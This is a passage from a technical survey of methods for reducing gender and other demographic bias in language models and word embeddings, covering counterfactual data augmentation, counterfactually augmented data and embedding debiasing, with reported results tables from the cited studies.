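Swapping one word in an English sentence usually leaves the rest grammatical. In Spanish, "el ingeniero alemán es muy experto" (the German engineer is very skilled) becomes "la ingeniera alemana es muy experta" for a woman, so the article and both adjectives change along with the noun. In Hebrew, verbs change too. Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, developed a method that makes these changes in four steps:

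1. Analyse the sentence to find each word's dictionary form, its grammatical features and the word it depends on.
2. Change the gender of a noun that refers to a person.
3. Work out which other words have to change gender.
4. Generate the new form of each of those words.

The third step uses a probability model. If mᵢ is the set of grammatical features of word i, and word i depends on word j, then

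P(features of all the words) ∝ ∏ φ(mᵢ) · ψ(mᵢ, mⱼ)

where ψ is high when the features of the two words agree. For "experto" and "ingeniero", it would be higher if both were feminine than if only one was. The other factor, φ, is larger when a word keeps its original features, which discourages unnecessary changes. The program fixes the noun's new gender and finds the most probable features for the other words.

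For comparison, native speakers rewrote 136 Spanish and 111 Hebrew sentences by hand. The program produced the correct form for 90% of the Spanish words and 87% of the Hebrew ones, not counting the nouns that the researchers had changed themselves. It more often missed a change than made a wrong one. For example, in "él es un ingeniero y escritor" (he is an engineer and a writer), it may change "ingeniero" but not "escritor", because it doesn't detect that both words refer to the same person.

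Zmigrod and colleagues then trained language models on a million Wikipedia sentences in each of four languages, with and without augmentation. They compared the log probabilities of masculine and feminine phrases like "the good engineer". Their method reduced the gap by a factor of 2.5 on average, and the factor ranged from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish. The table shows three phrases from the Spanish model.

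| Phrase | Original text | Naive swapping | Full re-inflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| El ingeniero bueno (masculine) | −27.63 | −27.80 | −28.50 |
| La ingeniera buena (feminine) | −31.34 | −31.65 | −30.46 |
| El ingeniera bueno (ungrammatical) | −32.22 | −27.06 | −33.49 |

Re-inflection reduced the gap between the masculine and feminine phrases from 3.71 to 1.96. Naive swapping slightly increased it, to 3.85, and made the ungrammatical phrase more probable than either correct one. Naive swapping changes the noun but not the words around it, so it added many sentences with "el ingeniera" to the training text and few with "la ingeniera".

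### Swapping in pretraining data

A correction made in pretraining could benefit every later use of a model. Webster, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (2020), using BERT and ALBERT, a similar but smaller Google model. They found the sentences in English Wikipedia that contained gendered words, added copies with those words swapped, and pretrained the models from scratch, training BERT for a million steps.

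Researchers also tried further training existing models on the swapped copies alone. This changed the associations more but sometimes reversed them, so that a model linked women to jobs mostly held by men. In the ten-sentence example, eight of the ten swapped copies contain "she", so a model that learns too much from them acquires the opposite bias.

Their tests covered both the models themselves and their behaviour after adaptation to a task:

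- In coreference resolution, they correlated how readily a model linked "she" to an occupation with women's actual share of that occupation.
- In sentence similarity, they checked whether a model rated "A nurse is walking" as closer to "A woman is walking" than to "A man is walking", and again correlated the difference with women's share of the job.
- For Bias in Bios, they measured how steeply the gap in true positive rates between women and men rose with women's share of the occupation.
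- A fill-in test used sentences like "Maria studied ___ at college" and counted the words that a model supplied significantly more often for one gender. One version used first names and the other gendered nouns like "poetess".

Lower values are better on every row of the table, which shows the large version of each model.

| Test | BERT, original | BERT, augmented | ALBERT, original | ALBERT, augmented |
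|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference (correlation) | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Sentence similarity (correlation) | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Bias in Bios (slope) | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Fill-in test, gendered nouns | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fill-in test, first names | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.7 |

Accuracy on the three tasks fell by at most 0.01. But augmentation mainly helped on the tests that used words from the swap list. It did little for first names, which weren't on the list, and nothing for the real biographies in Bias in Bios, which contain many other clues to gender. Webster and colleagues caution that some of the occupation labels in Bias in Bios are wrong, so they put less weight on that result.

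They then tested whether the effect spread to words outside the list. They continued training BERT on text in which they had swapped only names beginning with A to M, choosing the gender of each new name at random. The fill-in score for those names fell from 3.9 to 1.2. It also fell for words they had not swapped, from 2.5 to 2.0 for names beginning with N to Z and from 1.1 to 0.8 for gendered nouns. They interpret this as a sign that swapping weakens the model's general concept of gender and not just its associations with particular words. The spread was modest, though, so a long list is still useful.

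A model needs the concept of gender to understand a sentence about someone's grandmother, so weakening that concept is not always desirable. *DiFair* (2023), a benchmark that measures useful gender knowledge as well as bias, provides some evidence of this problem. It found that CDA largely removed BERT's tendency to show more bias in sentences with earlier dates, but caused a very large drop in the score for gender knowledge. Hall Maudslay and colleagues had found no such loss in word2vec, where their augmented embeddings were at least as good as the originals at completing analogies like "boy is to girl as nephew is to niece".

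### FairBERTa

*Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (Qian, Ross and colleagues, 2022) extended swapping to race and age, and included non-binary people. Word lists are unreliable for these attributes ("black" and "white" are often colours), so the researchers, at Facebook AI Research, paid 524 crowdworkers to rewrite texts. They used the resulting 98,583 pairs of original and rewritten texts to train a model that rewrites a passage to refer to a different demographic group.

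They then ran this rewriting model over the training text of RoBERTa, a BERT-type model. In each passage of 256 word pieces, the program chose a group word and a new group at random, and the rewriting model changed the passage to match. The rewritten passages replaced the originals, so the amount of text stayed the same. They trained the resulting model, FairBERTa, on 16 gigabytes and on 160 gigabytes of text.

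The HolisticBias rows in the table give the percentage of pairs of group descriptions that the model treats significantly differently. The WEAT and SEAT row gives the percentage of tests with a significant association. The ideal CrowS-Pairs score is 50.

| Test | RoBERTa, 16 GB | FairBERTa, 16 GB | RoBERTa, 160 GB | FairBERTa, 160 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HolisticBias, gender | 36.1 | 19.9 | 40.6 | 35.7 |
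| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 52.3 | 51.9 | 55.0 | 51.5 |
| HolisticBias, race | 27.3 | 23.8 | 28.4 | 27.6 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | 55.0 | 55.0 | 53.9 | 57.6 |
| HolisticBias, age | 42.9 | 38.9 | 36.4 | 41.7 |
| CrowS-Pairs, age | 50.6 | 63.2 | 66.7 | 63.2 |
| WEAT and SEAT | 53.5 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 36.7 |

Gender bias fell on every test, but the results for race and age were mixed. On HolisticBias, the gender result improved by 16.2 points with 16 gigabytes of text but by only 4.9 points with 160. The comparison at 160 gigabytes is less controlled because the researchers used the published RoBERTa model instead of training their own. At both sizes, FairBERTa performed slightly better than RoBERTa on average across six standard language tasks.

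Qian and colleagues also rewrote the examples for fine-tuning and measured how often a classifier changed its answer when a test text named a different group. With 160 gigabytes of pretraining text, RoBERTa changed 4.66% of its answers after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.23% after fine-tuning on rewritten examples. For FairBERTa, the figures were 3.57% and 3.19%. Rewriting the small fine-tuning set therefore achieved nearly all of the improvement on this test without pretraining a new model. However, the same model rewrote both the training and test texts, so the classifiers may do less well on texts rewritten by people.

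### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Pretraining experiments take a lot of processor time, which is one reason there have been few of them. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, cut this from over 500 hours to about 30 by using small BERT-type models trained on about 100 million words. For every sentence with a gendered term, they added a copy with the gender swapped, which made the corpus about 59% larger.

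They also included a control that earlier studies of augmentation in pretraining lacked, a model trained on a corpus with the same number of extra sentences, all exact duplicates of randomly chosen ones. Both kinds of addition lowered performance by a similar amount, though the model trained on swapped text nearly recovered with longer training. The swapped copies clearly reduced bias and the duplicates reduced it only slightly, so most of the reduction came from the swapping. Results were consistent across four random seeds. Rewriting the corpus by Qian and colleagues' method reduced bias further and slightly improved performance.

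Removing toxic sentences from the corpus also reduced bias, and removing the same number of harmless ones did not have the same effect. However, Welbl and colleagues found that toxicity filtering made models worse at predicting text about marginalized groups.

The bias score in these experiments was an average of scores on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, both of which contain many faulty items. Trhlik and colleagues say that their small models can't handle more advanced tests of behaviour, and that promising methods still need testing on larger models. They don't regard masked models as a replacement for generative ones, and call for a way to study generative models with similarly little compute.

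Experiments on generative models have instead altered the text used for fine-tuning. In *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning*, Srivastava, Mardziel and colleagues (2024) studied DistilGPT2, a small GPT-type model. Differential privacy adds noise during training so that a model reveals little about any single record, but it also made this model more biased. The gap in toxicity between the model's continuations of prompts about women and those about men was 0.016 after ordinary fine-tuning, and between 0.052 and 0.087 with differential privacy. Srivastava and colleagues attribute the increase to the noise, which they say obscures rare combinations, such as women in male-dominated jobs, more than common ones. Naive CDA makes the rare and common combinations equally frequent, and it reduced the added bias.

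Results for larger models are less encouraging. In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) removed strong stereotypes from text, balanced its mentions of different groups, and used it to fine-tune models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Their version of CDA used a language model to choose natural replacements and check the results. It skipped sentences about politics or history, where a swap could create false statements. The text became measurably more balanced, but the models did not consistently do better on bias benchmarks.

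Görge and colleagues warn that some earlier studies compared a model fine-tuned on debiased text with only the original pretrained model. Fine-tuning on any text can change a bias score, so the debiased model should be compared with one fine-tuned on the unaltered version of the same text.

Their balancing method may also explain part of the disappointing result. It changed only enough sentences to make the total mentions of each group roughly equal. Suppose a corpus mentions doctors with "he" eight times and "she" twice, and nurses with the reverse. Both pronouns occur ten times, so this method would change nothing, and a model could still learn both stereotypes. Adding a swapped copy of every sentence would give each occupation ten of each pronoun.

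## When a swapped sentence is not a true counterpart

CDA treats a text and its swapped copy as identical except for the group they mention. This is reasonable for "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", but in ordinary text it depends on several assumptions:

- The copy is grammatical.
- The copy is still true, or at least as plausible as the original.
- The swapped words differ in nothing but the group.
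- The word list covers the relevant groups, and each group has a clear opposite.
- Nothing else in the copy points to the original group.
- The original label is still correct.

### Broken sentences and false ones

Words with two meanings cause some of the worst grammatical errors. Tokpo and Calders (2023), in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, applied Hall Maudslay and colleagues' word list to the biographies in Bias in Bios. A woman with a "Bachelor and Masters of Accountancy" became a man with a "Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy". Words missing from the list cause other errors. In another biography, the program changed "Laura" to "Anthony" and "her" to "his" but left "herself" unchanged.

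Görge and colleagues had one person check 100 sentences from a simple swapping program. The program made the right decision for 40% of sentences when it swapped gender, 23% for age and 6% for religion. It chose replacements at random from the other group's words, so a list of fixed pairs would probably do better. But even a low error rate matters because CDA changes so much text. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) reports swapped copies for about 78% of training passages in its gender experiments and 65% in its race experiments.

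A swapped sentence can be grammatical but false. "She gave birth in March" becomes "He gave birth in March", which is false of nearly all men. Changing "woman" to "man" in "The first woman to lead a British government took office in 1979" also makes the sentence false. In *FairFlow*, Tokpo and Calders (2024) give the example of a beauty queen's biography, which word swapping turns into the biography of a man who won Miss Earth. They advise caution wherever facts matter.

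How much this matters depends on the model's purpose. A toxicity classifier loses little by training on a false sentence about a beauty contest, but a language model that people ask for facts might repeat it. A developer can leave historical and political sentences unswapped, as Görge and colleagues did, but any stereotypes in those sentences then stay in the data.

### Pairs that are not equivalent

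Some published lists pair words that differ in much more than gender. The list that Srivastava and colleagues used for CDA includes "governor" and "matron", "tutors" and "governesses", and "bachelor" and "spinster". Swapping the first pair turns "The governor signed the bill" into a sentence about a woman with a different and less powerful job. "Spinster" is often disparaging and "bachelor" usually isn't, so replacing "bachelor" with "spinster" can add a slight insult to a neutral sentence.

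Such pairs are still in use. *GKnow* (2026), a benchmark for separating gender bias from factual knowledge of gender, pairs "spinster" with "bachelor" and "nymph" with "swain" in its word lists. Görge and colleagues reviewed a widely used list of 222 gender pairs and kept 171. Their criteria excluded ambiguous words and words that only suggest a group, the way "nurse" suggests women.

### Groups without an opposite

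A two-column list leaves out nonbinary people, and adding a third column is not straightforward. *MisgenderMender* (2024) describes a table of feminine, masculine and gender-neutral words, for which GPT-4 supplied the neutral terms. Every row in which the neutral term was the same as the masculine one had to be dropped. Neutral pronouns can also require changes to other words, as when "he is" becomes "they are".

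A religion has no single opposite, so with five religions, a developer has to choose one of four replacements or make four copies of each sentence. After review, Görge and colleagues had 75 words for Islam and 18 for Buddhism, which left many of the words for Islam without a Buddhist counterpart. Writers also rarely mention that someone is not disabled, so most sentences about non-disabled people contain no word to swap.

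### Clues that remain

A copy can also keep other signs of the original group, such as a first name. Hall Maudslay and colleagues measured this with a WEAT that uses first names to represent gender and tests their association with career and family words. In embeddings of news text, the effect size was 1.74 before treatment and 1.79 after naive augmentation, which doesn't swap names. With substitution and name swapping it fell to 1.45, so most of the association remained.

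Earlier researchers replaced names with a placeholder. Tokpo and Calders object that real text contains names, so when people use the model, its input will still contain the old correlations.

CDA can still reduce bias despite these failures. In Tokpo and Calders' 2023 experiment, CDA with the same word list that produced "Spinster and Mistresses" cut a classifier's gap in true positive rates between men and women from 0.105 to 0.045. A wrong label may be more serious, because it directly trains a classifier to give the wrong answer. Labels usually stay correct after a swap in coreference resolution or occupation prediction, but not always in toxicity detection, where replacing "gay" in "That's so gay" can remove the insult.

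### Edits that are meant to change the label

Counterfactually augmented data (CAD) has a similar name but works differently. People make the smallest edit that changes a text's correct label, such as turning a sexist post into a harmless one, and the classifier trains on both versions.

| | What changes | What stays the same | What the classifier should learn to ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) | The group | The label | The group |
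| Counterfactually augmented data (CAD) | The label and the words that determine it | The rest of the text | The rest of the text |

A model trained on CAD may ignore useful evidence in the parts of the text that were not edited. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, illustrate this with a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence describes two children eating pizza. "The two children are eating something" follows from it, but no longer does if an editor replaces "eating" with "drinking". A model trained on such edits can learn to check only the verb. It would then miss the contradiction in "The three children are eating something".

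They made the argument exact with a simple linear model. Each text has a label y of +1 or −1, robust features whose relation to the label is stable, and spurious features whose relation to it can change. The robust features average yμ. An ideal edit moves them by −2yμ, to the average for the opposite label, and leaves the spurious features unchanged. The spurious features then have the same values under both labels, so the model gives them a weight of zero.

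If an editor changes only some of the robust features, the others also have the same values under both labels, and the model ignores them too. Let μ₁ be the part of μ that belongs to the edited features, and scale μ to length 1. Under Joshi and He's assumptions, the edited data give a worse model than no edits at all if

‖μ₁‖² < (1 + √13)/6 ≈ 0.77

Editing half of the useful evidence, measured this way, would therefore do more harm than good.

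Their experiments with RoBERTa showed the same problem. A model trained on edits that inserted words was 79.3% accurate on other insertions but only 55.0% accurate on edits that added or removed a negation. A model trained on the same number of unedited examples was 69.3% accurate on the negation edits. Training on several kinds of edit helped, but on a different dataset, RoBERTa was still less accurate after training on the full edited data than on ordinary examples (70.0% against 73.8%). The edits also strengthened models' existing shortcut of treating words like "not" as a sign of contradiction.

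In abuse detection, editors often change identity terms. Removing "women" may be the easiest way to make a post non-sexist, but the word then appears only in the sexist version. In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) tested whether this increases false positives. They trained BERT classifiers with and without edited posts, and tested them on HateCheck and on tweets containing gender or identity words.

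| Task and test set | False positive rate, original data | False positive rate, with edits | Share missed, original data | Share missed, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, tweets | 16% | 37% | 64% | 33% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 32% | 49% | 57% | 41% |
| Hate speech, tweets | 36% | 43% | 44% | 24% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24% | 8% | 35% | 13% |

False positives rose in three of the four tests, and more than doubled in one. The classifiers also missed much less abuse, so part of the increase may have occurred because they were more likely to flag any post. A comparison at matched thresholds would show how much. On HateCheck, classifiers trained only on edits to the abusive content itself, such as gender words, had the highest false positive rates, and mixing in other types of edits reduced them.

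The exception in the last row fits this explanation. More than half of the hate speech edits changed emotional words, for example from hatred to affection. The classifier trained on these edits correctly accepted sentences like "I absolutely adore Muslims", which the original classifier had flagged.

Writing these edits by hand is expensive. In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers for sexism and hate speech with edits by humans, ChatGPT and two smaller models. On data from new sources, human edits worked best for hate speech, and a mixture of human and machine edits worked best for sexism. ChatGPT's edits came close to the human ones, but the smaller models often failed to change the label. One turned a complaint about female engineering teachers into one about "female managers teachers", which is still sexist but would enter the training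 data as harmless.

### Training a model to write the counterpart

A language model can use the context to avoid many of the errors that word lists cause in CDA. To train one, a developer needs pairs of original and correctly swapped texts. Qian and colleagues paid crowdworkers to write them. Tokpo and Calders' 2023 method instead repairs the output of a word list:

1. Swap the words and names on Hall Maudslay and colleagues' list.
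2. Use ELECTRA, a model trained to detect replaced words, to find words that don't fit their context, such as "Spinster" before "of Accountancy". Replace them with blanks.
3. Fill the blanks with BART, a model that can generate missing text.
4. Discard any text whose apparent gender hasn't changed, according to a BERT classifier.

They then fine-tuned a second copy of BART to turn the original texts into the repaired ones. Its loss had two parts:

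L = −Σ log P(next word of the repaired text) − log P(opposite gender | output)

The first part rewards BART for reproducing the repaired text. The second uses a separate gender classifier to penalise output that still suggests the original gender.

They measured fluency by perplexity, which is lower when a language model predicts the text better. On biographies, the new method and the word list had almost the same perplexity (59.7 and 59.8), but on online comments the new method's was lower (92.8 compared with 109.5).

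The original comments had a perplexity of 100.8, so the model's versions were more predictable. The model had presumably tidied up the text as well as changing the gender. Some of its changes also affected the meaning. In one biography, it corrected "Spinster of Nursing" to "Master of Nursing", although the woman in the original had a bachelor's degree. The new sentence is fluent but gives the man a higher qualification.

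The effect on bias was mixed. For classifiers trained on biographies, the gap in true positive rates was 0.043 with the new method and 0.045 with the word list. For toxicity classifiers, the word list gave smaller gaps in both true positive rates (0.021 against 0.039) and false positive rates (0.126 against 0.161).

### FairFlow

The 2023 method still needs a word list to start from. FairFlow builds its own from a single pair such as "she" and "he":

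1. Collect BERT's vectors for every "she" and "he" in a set of Wikipedia articles, and train a small classifier to tell them apart. Any other word that the classifier confidently assigns to one side joins that group.
2. Train a reversible network to rearrange each vector so that the first few numbers hold the gender information. Replace those numbers with the other group's average, reverse the process, and see which word results. "Actress", for example, becomes "actor".
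3. Swap these words, along with names, and repair the text with ELECTRA and BART as before.
4. Fine-tune BART on the resulting pairs.

Tokpo and Calders also tested a version that starts from the manual list. They deliberately made the training data more biased by assigning most toxic comments and most female-dominated jobs to women. The gaps in the table are differences in a classifier's error rates between men and women.

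| Measure | Original text | Word list | FairFlow, manual list | FairFlow, automatic list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, biographies | 41.0 | 43.5 | 42.8 | 39.9 |
| Perplexity, comments | 69.7 | 76.4 | 65.8 | 64.0 |
| True positive gap, biographies | 0.133 | 0.055 | 0.044 | 0.057 |
| True positive gap, comments | 0.120 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.040 |
| False positive gap, biographies | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.065 | 0.070 |
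| False positive gap, comments | 0.160 | 0.070 | 0.065 | 0.080 |

Simple word swapping produced nearly all of the reduction in bias. FairFlow with the manual list reduced it slightly further, but with only about 250 toxic test comments per gender, the difference between 0.010 and 0.005 is about one comment. The automatic list gave the most fluent text but larger gaps on comments than the ordinary word list. Accuracy was similar for all three methods and slightly higher than with the original data.

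The automatic list also has odd pairs, including "Jesus" and "Mary". FairFlow can handle attributes other than gender, but the developer still has to choose two groups. Given "Catholic" and "Muslim", it took a sentence about a man who converted to Roman Catholicism in 1579 and replaced the religion with Sunni Islam. The new sentence is fluent but historically false.

### Context-CDA

*Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) addresses the concern that fine-tuning on crudely swapped text makes a model worse at language. Its method, Context-CDA, first swaps the gender words in a collection of news commentary. It then prompts Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an existing model rather than one specially trained for the task, to rephrase each swapped sentence and add context so that it reads more like natural text.

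The smaller model that they want to debias may find some of these sentences confusing, so the next step filters them by semantic entropy. This measures uncertainty about meaning rather than wording. The program samples several rephrasings of a sentence and groups those that imply each other. It then adds up the probabilities within each group:

semantic entropy ≈ −average over groups of log P(group | sentence)

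The entropy is low when nearly all the rephrasings mean the same thing and high when they spread over many meanings. Parihar and colleagues dropped the 30% of sentences with the highest entropy and fine-tuned the smaller model on the rest.

In the table, the language score is the percentage of StereoSet items in which a model prefers a sensible option to an unrelated one. The ideal value for both bias scores is 50.

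| Model | StereoSet bias | CrowS-Pairs bias | Language score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, original | 60.0 | 58.0 | 79.9 |
| BERT, ordinary CDA | 58.6 | 55.0 | 68.4 |
| BERT, Context-CDA | 57.8 | 53.4 | 78.7 |
| GPT-2, original | 63.2 | 51.5 | 77.5 |
| GPT-2, ordinary CDA | 57.3 | 50.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-2, Context-CDA | 56.1 | 50.8 | 75.3 |

Context-CDA's main advantage over ordinary CDA was in language quality. It lowered BERT's language score by only 1.2 points, compared with 11.5 for ordinary CDA. The additional reduction in bias was small. Parihar and colleagues conclude that Context-CDA beats ordinary CDA on every intrinsic measure, but for GPT-2, ordinary CDA was closer to the ideal score of 50 on CrowS-Pairs. The two methods did about equally well on Bias in Bios. Both intrinsic benchmarks also contain many faulty items, so differences of a point or two mean little.

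It isn't clear how much of the gain in language quality depends on the swapping. Fluent text from Llama might preserve a model's language score whether or not the genders were swapped, and fine-tuning a model on rephrased but unswapped sentences would test this. The added context also means the two versions no longer differ only in gender. If Llama adds different details to sentences about women and men, it can reintroduce associations that the swap removed.

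### A pipeline for larger models

Görge and colleagues' December 2025 pipeline combines several of these ideas and tests the data separately from the models. It has four stages:

1. GPT-4.1 generates words for each group, and a person reviews them. For gender, this left 142 pairs.
2. A program counts how often the words for each group appear.
3. One language model flags possible stereotypes, and a larger one identifies features such as how far a sentence generalises about a group. A formula turns these into a score, and the pipeline removes sentences above a threshold.
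4. The program swaps words from the more common group for words from the less common one. In the context-aware version, a language model chooses most of the replacements and checks the finished sentence.

The count in the second stage gives a score for imbalance. With M groups, it is

imbalance = ½ Σ |group's share of the words − 1/M|

The corpus consisted of 50 million word pieces from news, Wikipedia and other web text. It contained 592,243 male words (71.6%) and 235,461 female words (28.4%), so the imbalance was 0.216. The table shows the imbalance before and after swapping and how often a human checker agreed with the program's decision to change a sentence or leave it alone.

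| Attribute | Imbalance, original | Imbalance, simple swapping | Imbalance, context-aware | Correct decisions, simple swapping | Correct decisions, context-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.216 | 0.121 | 0.080 | 40% | 77% |
| Age | 0.355 | 0.054 | 0.334 | 23% | 78% |
| Religion | 0.409 | 0.217 | 0.378 | 6% | 46% |

The data clearly became more balanced for gender, and the context-aware version also produced better sentences. For age and religion, developers had to choose between balance and sentence quality. Simple swapping balanced the data, but most of its decisions were wrong, while the context-aware version changed so few sentences that the imbalance hardly changed. Görge and colleagues explain that English sentences often mention gender incidentally, as in "The engineer said she would review the code". Writers usually mention religion or age only when it is relevant, so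 a swap is more likely to make the sentence wrong.

The pipeline also removed 13,452 sentences that a detector flagged as strongly gender-stereotyped, which reduced stereotyping in the data. The detector was right about 80% of the time on 134 hand-labelled sentences from the corpus.

Görge and colleagues fine-tuned three models, with 0.6, 1 and 8 billion parameters, on the gender data to see whether this made them less biased. The table shows results for the largest, Llama 3.1 8B. For the last two rows, the model completed sentences such as "The nurse is a". These rows give the percentage of gendered words in its completions that were female, calculated from the published imbalance scores.

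| Test | Before fine-tuning | Unaltered text | Simple swapping | Context-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs (ideal 50) | 64.1 | 60.3 | 63.1 | 62.5 |
| BBQ, ambiguous gender questions (ideal 0) | 0.112 | 0.016 | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| HellaSwag, choosing sensible endings (higher is better) | 60.0 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.6 |
| Female words, stereotypically female jobs (ideal 50) | 71 | 60 | 85 | 74 |
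| Female words, stereotypically male jobs (ideal 50) | 21 | 20 | 64 | 47 |

The model trained on context-aware data scored as less biased than the original on CrowS-Pairs and BBQ. But fine-tuning on unaltered text reduced both bias scores further, so the improvement can't be attributed to the context-aware data. Among the smaller models, the one with 1 billion parameters scored better with context-aware data than with unaltered text on both tests, while the one with 0.6 billion did so only on BBQ.

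The context-aware data affected the job completions but did not reduce bias uniformly. For stereotypically male jobs, it brought the model close to an even split. For stereotypically female jobs, it led the model to produce more female words than the unaltered text did. This is probably because the pipeline swapped words only from male to female, which gave the model new sentences about female engineers but none about male nurses, and turned some existing sentences about male nurses into sentences about women.

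## Removing group information from embeddings

A developer who already has a trained embedding can edit its vectors directly, which usually takes far less computation than training a model on altered text. The difficulty is finding the part of each vector that carries group information and removing it without damaging the rest.

### Finding and removing a gender direction

The best-known method, which Bolukbasi and colleagues developed for word2vec in 2016, starts by looking for a direction that represents gender. Subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" gives a direction from male to female, but a single pair is unreliable because words have other uses. "Man", for example, is also an exclamation and a verb. The researchers therefore took the differences for ten pairs, including she/he, mother/father and Mary/John, and applied principal component analysis, which finds the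 directions along which a set of vectors varies most. One direction accounted for most of the variation. They scaled it to length 1 and used it as the gender direction g.

The next step, neutralizing, removes each gender-neutral word's component along g and rescales the remainder to length 1:

w_new = (w − (w·g)g) / ‖w − (w·g)g‖

Suppose vectors have only two numbers and the gender direction is (1, 0). A word at (−0.6, 0.8) has a gender component of −0.6. Removing that component leaves (0, 0.8), and dividing by the length, 0.8, gives the unit vector (0, 1).

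The last step, equalizing, adjusts pairs like "grandmother" and "grandfather". Their vectors differ in more than the gender direction, so a neutral word like "babysit" can still be closer to one than to the other. Equalizing gives both words the same component outside the gender direction and places them at equal distances on either side of zero along it. If μ is the average of the pair and ν is μ without its gender component, the new vectors are

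ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g and ν − √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g

In the two-dimensional example, let "grandmother" be (0.8, 0.6) and "grandfather" be (−0.6, 0.8). Their average is (0.1, 0.7), so ν is (0, 0.7) and the new vectors are about (0.71, 0.7) and (−0.71, 0.7). The neutral word at (0, 1) used to have a dot product of 0.6 with "grandmother" and 0.8 with "grandfather", and now has 0.7 with both.

The method also requires a list of neutral words. Bolukbasi and colleagues collected 218 gender-specific words using dictionary definitions and trained a linear classifier to find more. This gave 6,449 gender-specific entries among the 3 million in the embedding, and they treated the rest as neutral.

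Crowdworkers judged 150 she/he analogies generated by the embedding before and after treatment. The share that at least half of the workers considered stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%. The original embedding completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse", and the treated one completed it with "physician". Scores on three standard tests of embedding quality changed by at most 0.4 points.

Equalizing can remove useful distinctions. For example, people "grandfather" a regulation but don't "grandmother" one, and an equalized embedding loses this difference. Bolukbasi and colleagues also tried a softer version that balances removing gender against preserving the original dot products between words, but it reduced stereotyped analogies less.

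Another approach is to separate gender information during training. In *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018) introduced GN-GloVe, a version of GloVe trained to put most of the gender information in the last number of each vector. Training pushes the last numbers of male and female words apart, and pushes the other numbers of neutral words to be perpendicular to the gender direction. A developer who doesn't want gender information can then drop the last number. However, *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (2019) points out that GN-GloVe can't correct an existing embedding because it has to learn one from scratch. According to *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019), it was unclear whether either method would work for languages with grammatical gender.

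### Why the bias survives

Both methods measure a neutral word's bias by its component along the gender direction, and both target that component. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, argued that this mostly hides the bias. They left out words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother", and recorded which way the other words had leaned before the treatment. They then tested whether the treated vectors still revealed this in three ways:

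- An algorithm sorted the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words into two clusters, without knowing which words were which.
- A nonlinear classifier learned the lean of 1,000 words and predicted it for 4,000 others.
- For each profession, they counted the male-leaning words among its nearest neighbours and correlated this number with the profession's original lean.

| Test | Original word2vec | After Bolukbasi and colleagues' method | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
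|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match the original lean | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Accuracy of the classifier | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Correlation with neighbours, professions | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

Removing the gender direction hardly changes the similarity between most neutral words. The dot product of two word vectors is the product of their gender components plus the dot product of everything else. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured an average absolute gender component of 0.08 for 327 occupations. For two occupations with this component, gender adds only 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064 to their dot product. If their dot product was 0.5, neutralizing and rescaling the vectors lowers it to about 0.497. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

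Removing the direction affects some associations between neutral words. Bolukbasi and colleagues estimated that gender accounted for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball". Before the removal, "receptionist" was among the five occupations that leaned most towards "softball" rather than "football". Afterwards, "infielder" and "major leaguer" ranked above it, though "bookkeeper" stayed in the top five.

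Gonen and Goldberg consider these remaining associations more dangerous than a word's link to "he" or "she". A program that learns from biased hiring decisions could favour words typical of men's résumés, even if none of those words is closer to "he" than to "she".

Their tests probably overstate the unwanted part of the bias, because words also cluster by topic. The most female-leaning words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male-leaning ones included "rookie" and "training camp". An algorithm that only separated clothing and childcare from sport would do fairly well on these tests. However, a classifier that screens job applicants can still use topics as a substitute for gender.

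### When debiasing makes a classifier less fair

Debiasing an embedding can increase bias on a task that uses it. *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi, 2019) compares neural networks that use different versions of GloVe to predict occupations from the biographies in Bias in Bios. It tests the standard debiasing method against what it calls strong debiasing, which neutralizes every word, including "he" and "she". It also tests deleting gendered words from the text.

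The gap in the table is the average difference in true positive rates between women and men. The last column shows how accurately a separate classifier could predict a person's gender from the network's internal representation of the biography.

| Version | Accuracy on occupations | Gap | Accuracy on gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GloVe | 81.8% | 0.091 | 86% |
| Gendered words deleted | 80.4% | 0.070 | 68% |
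| Standard debiasing | 80.7% | 0.119 | 88% |
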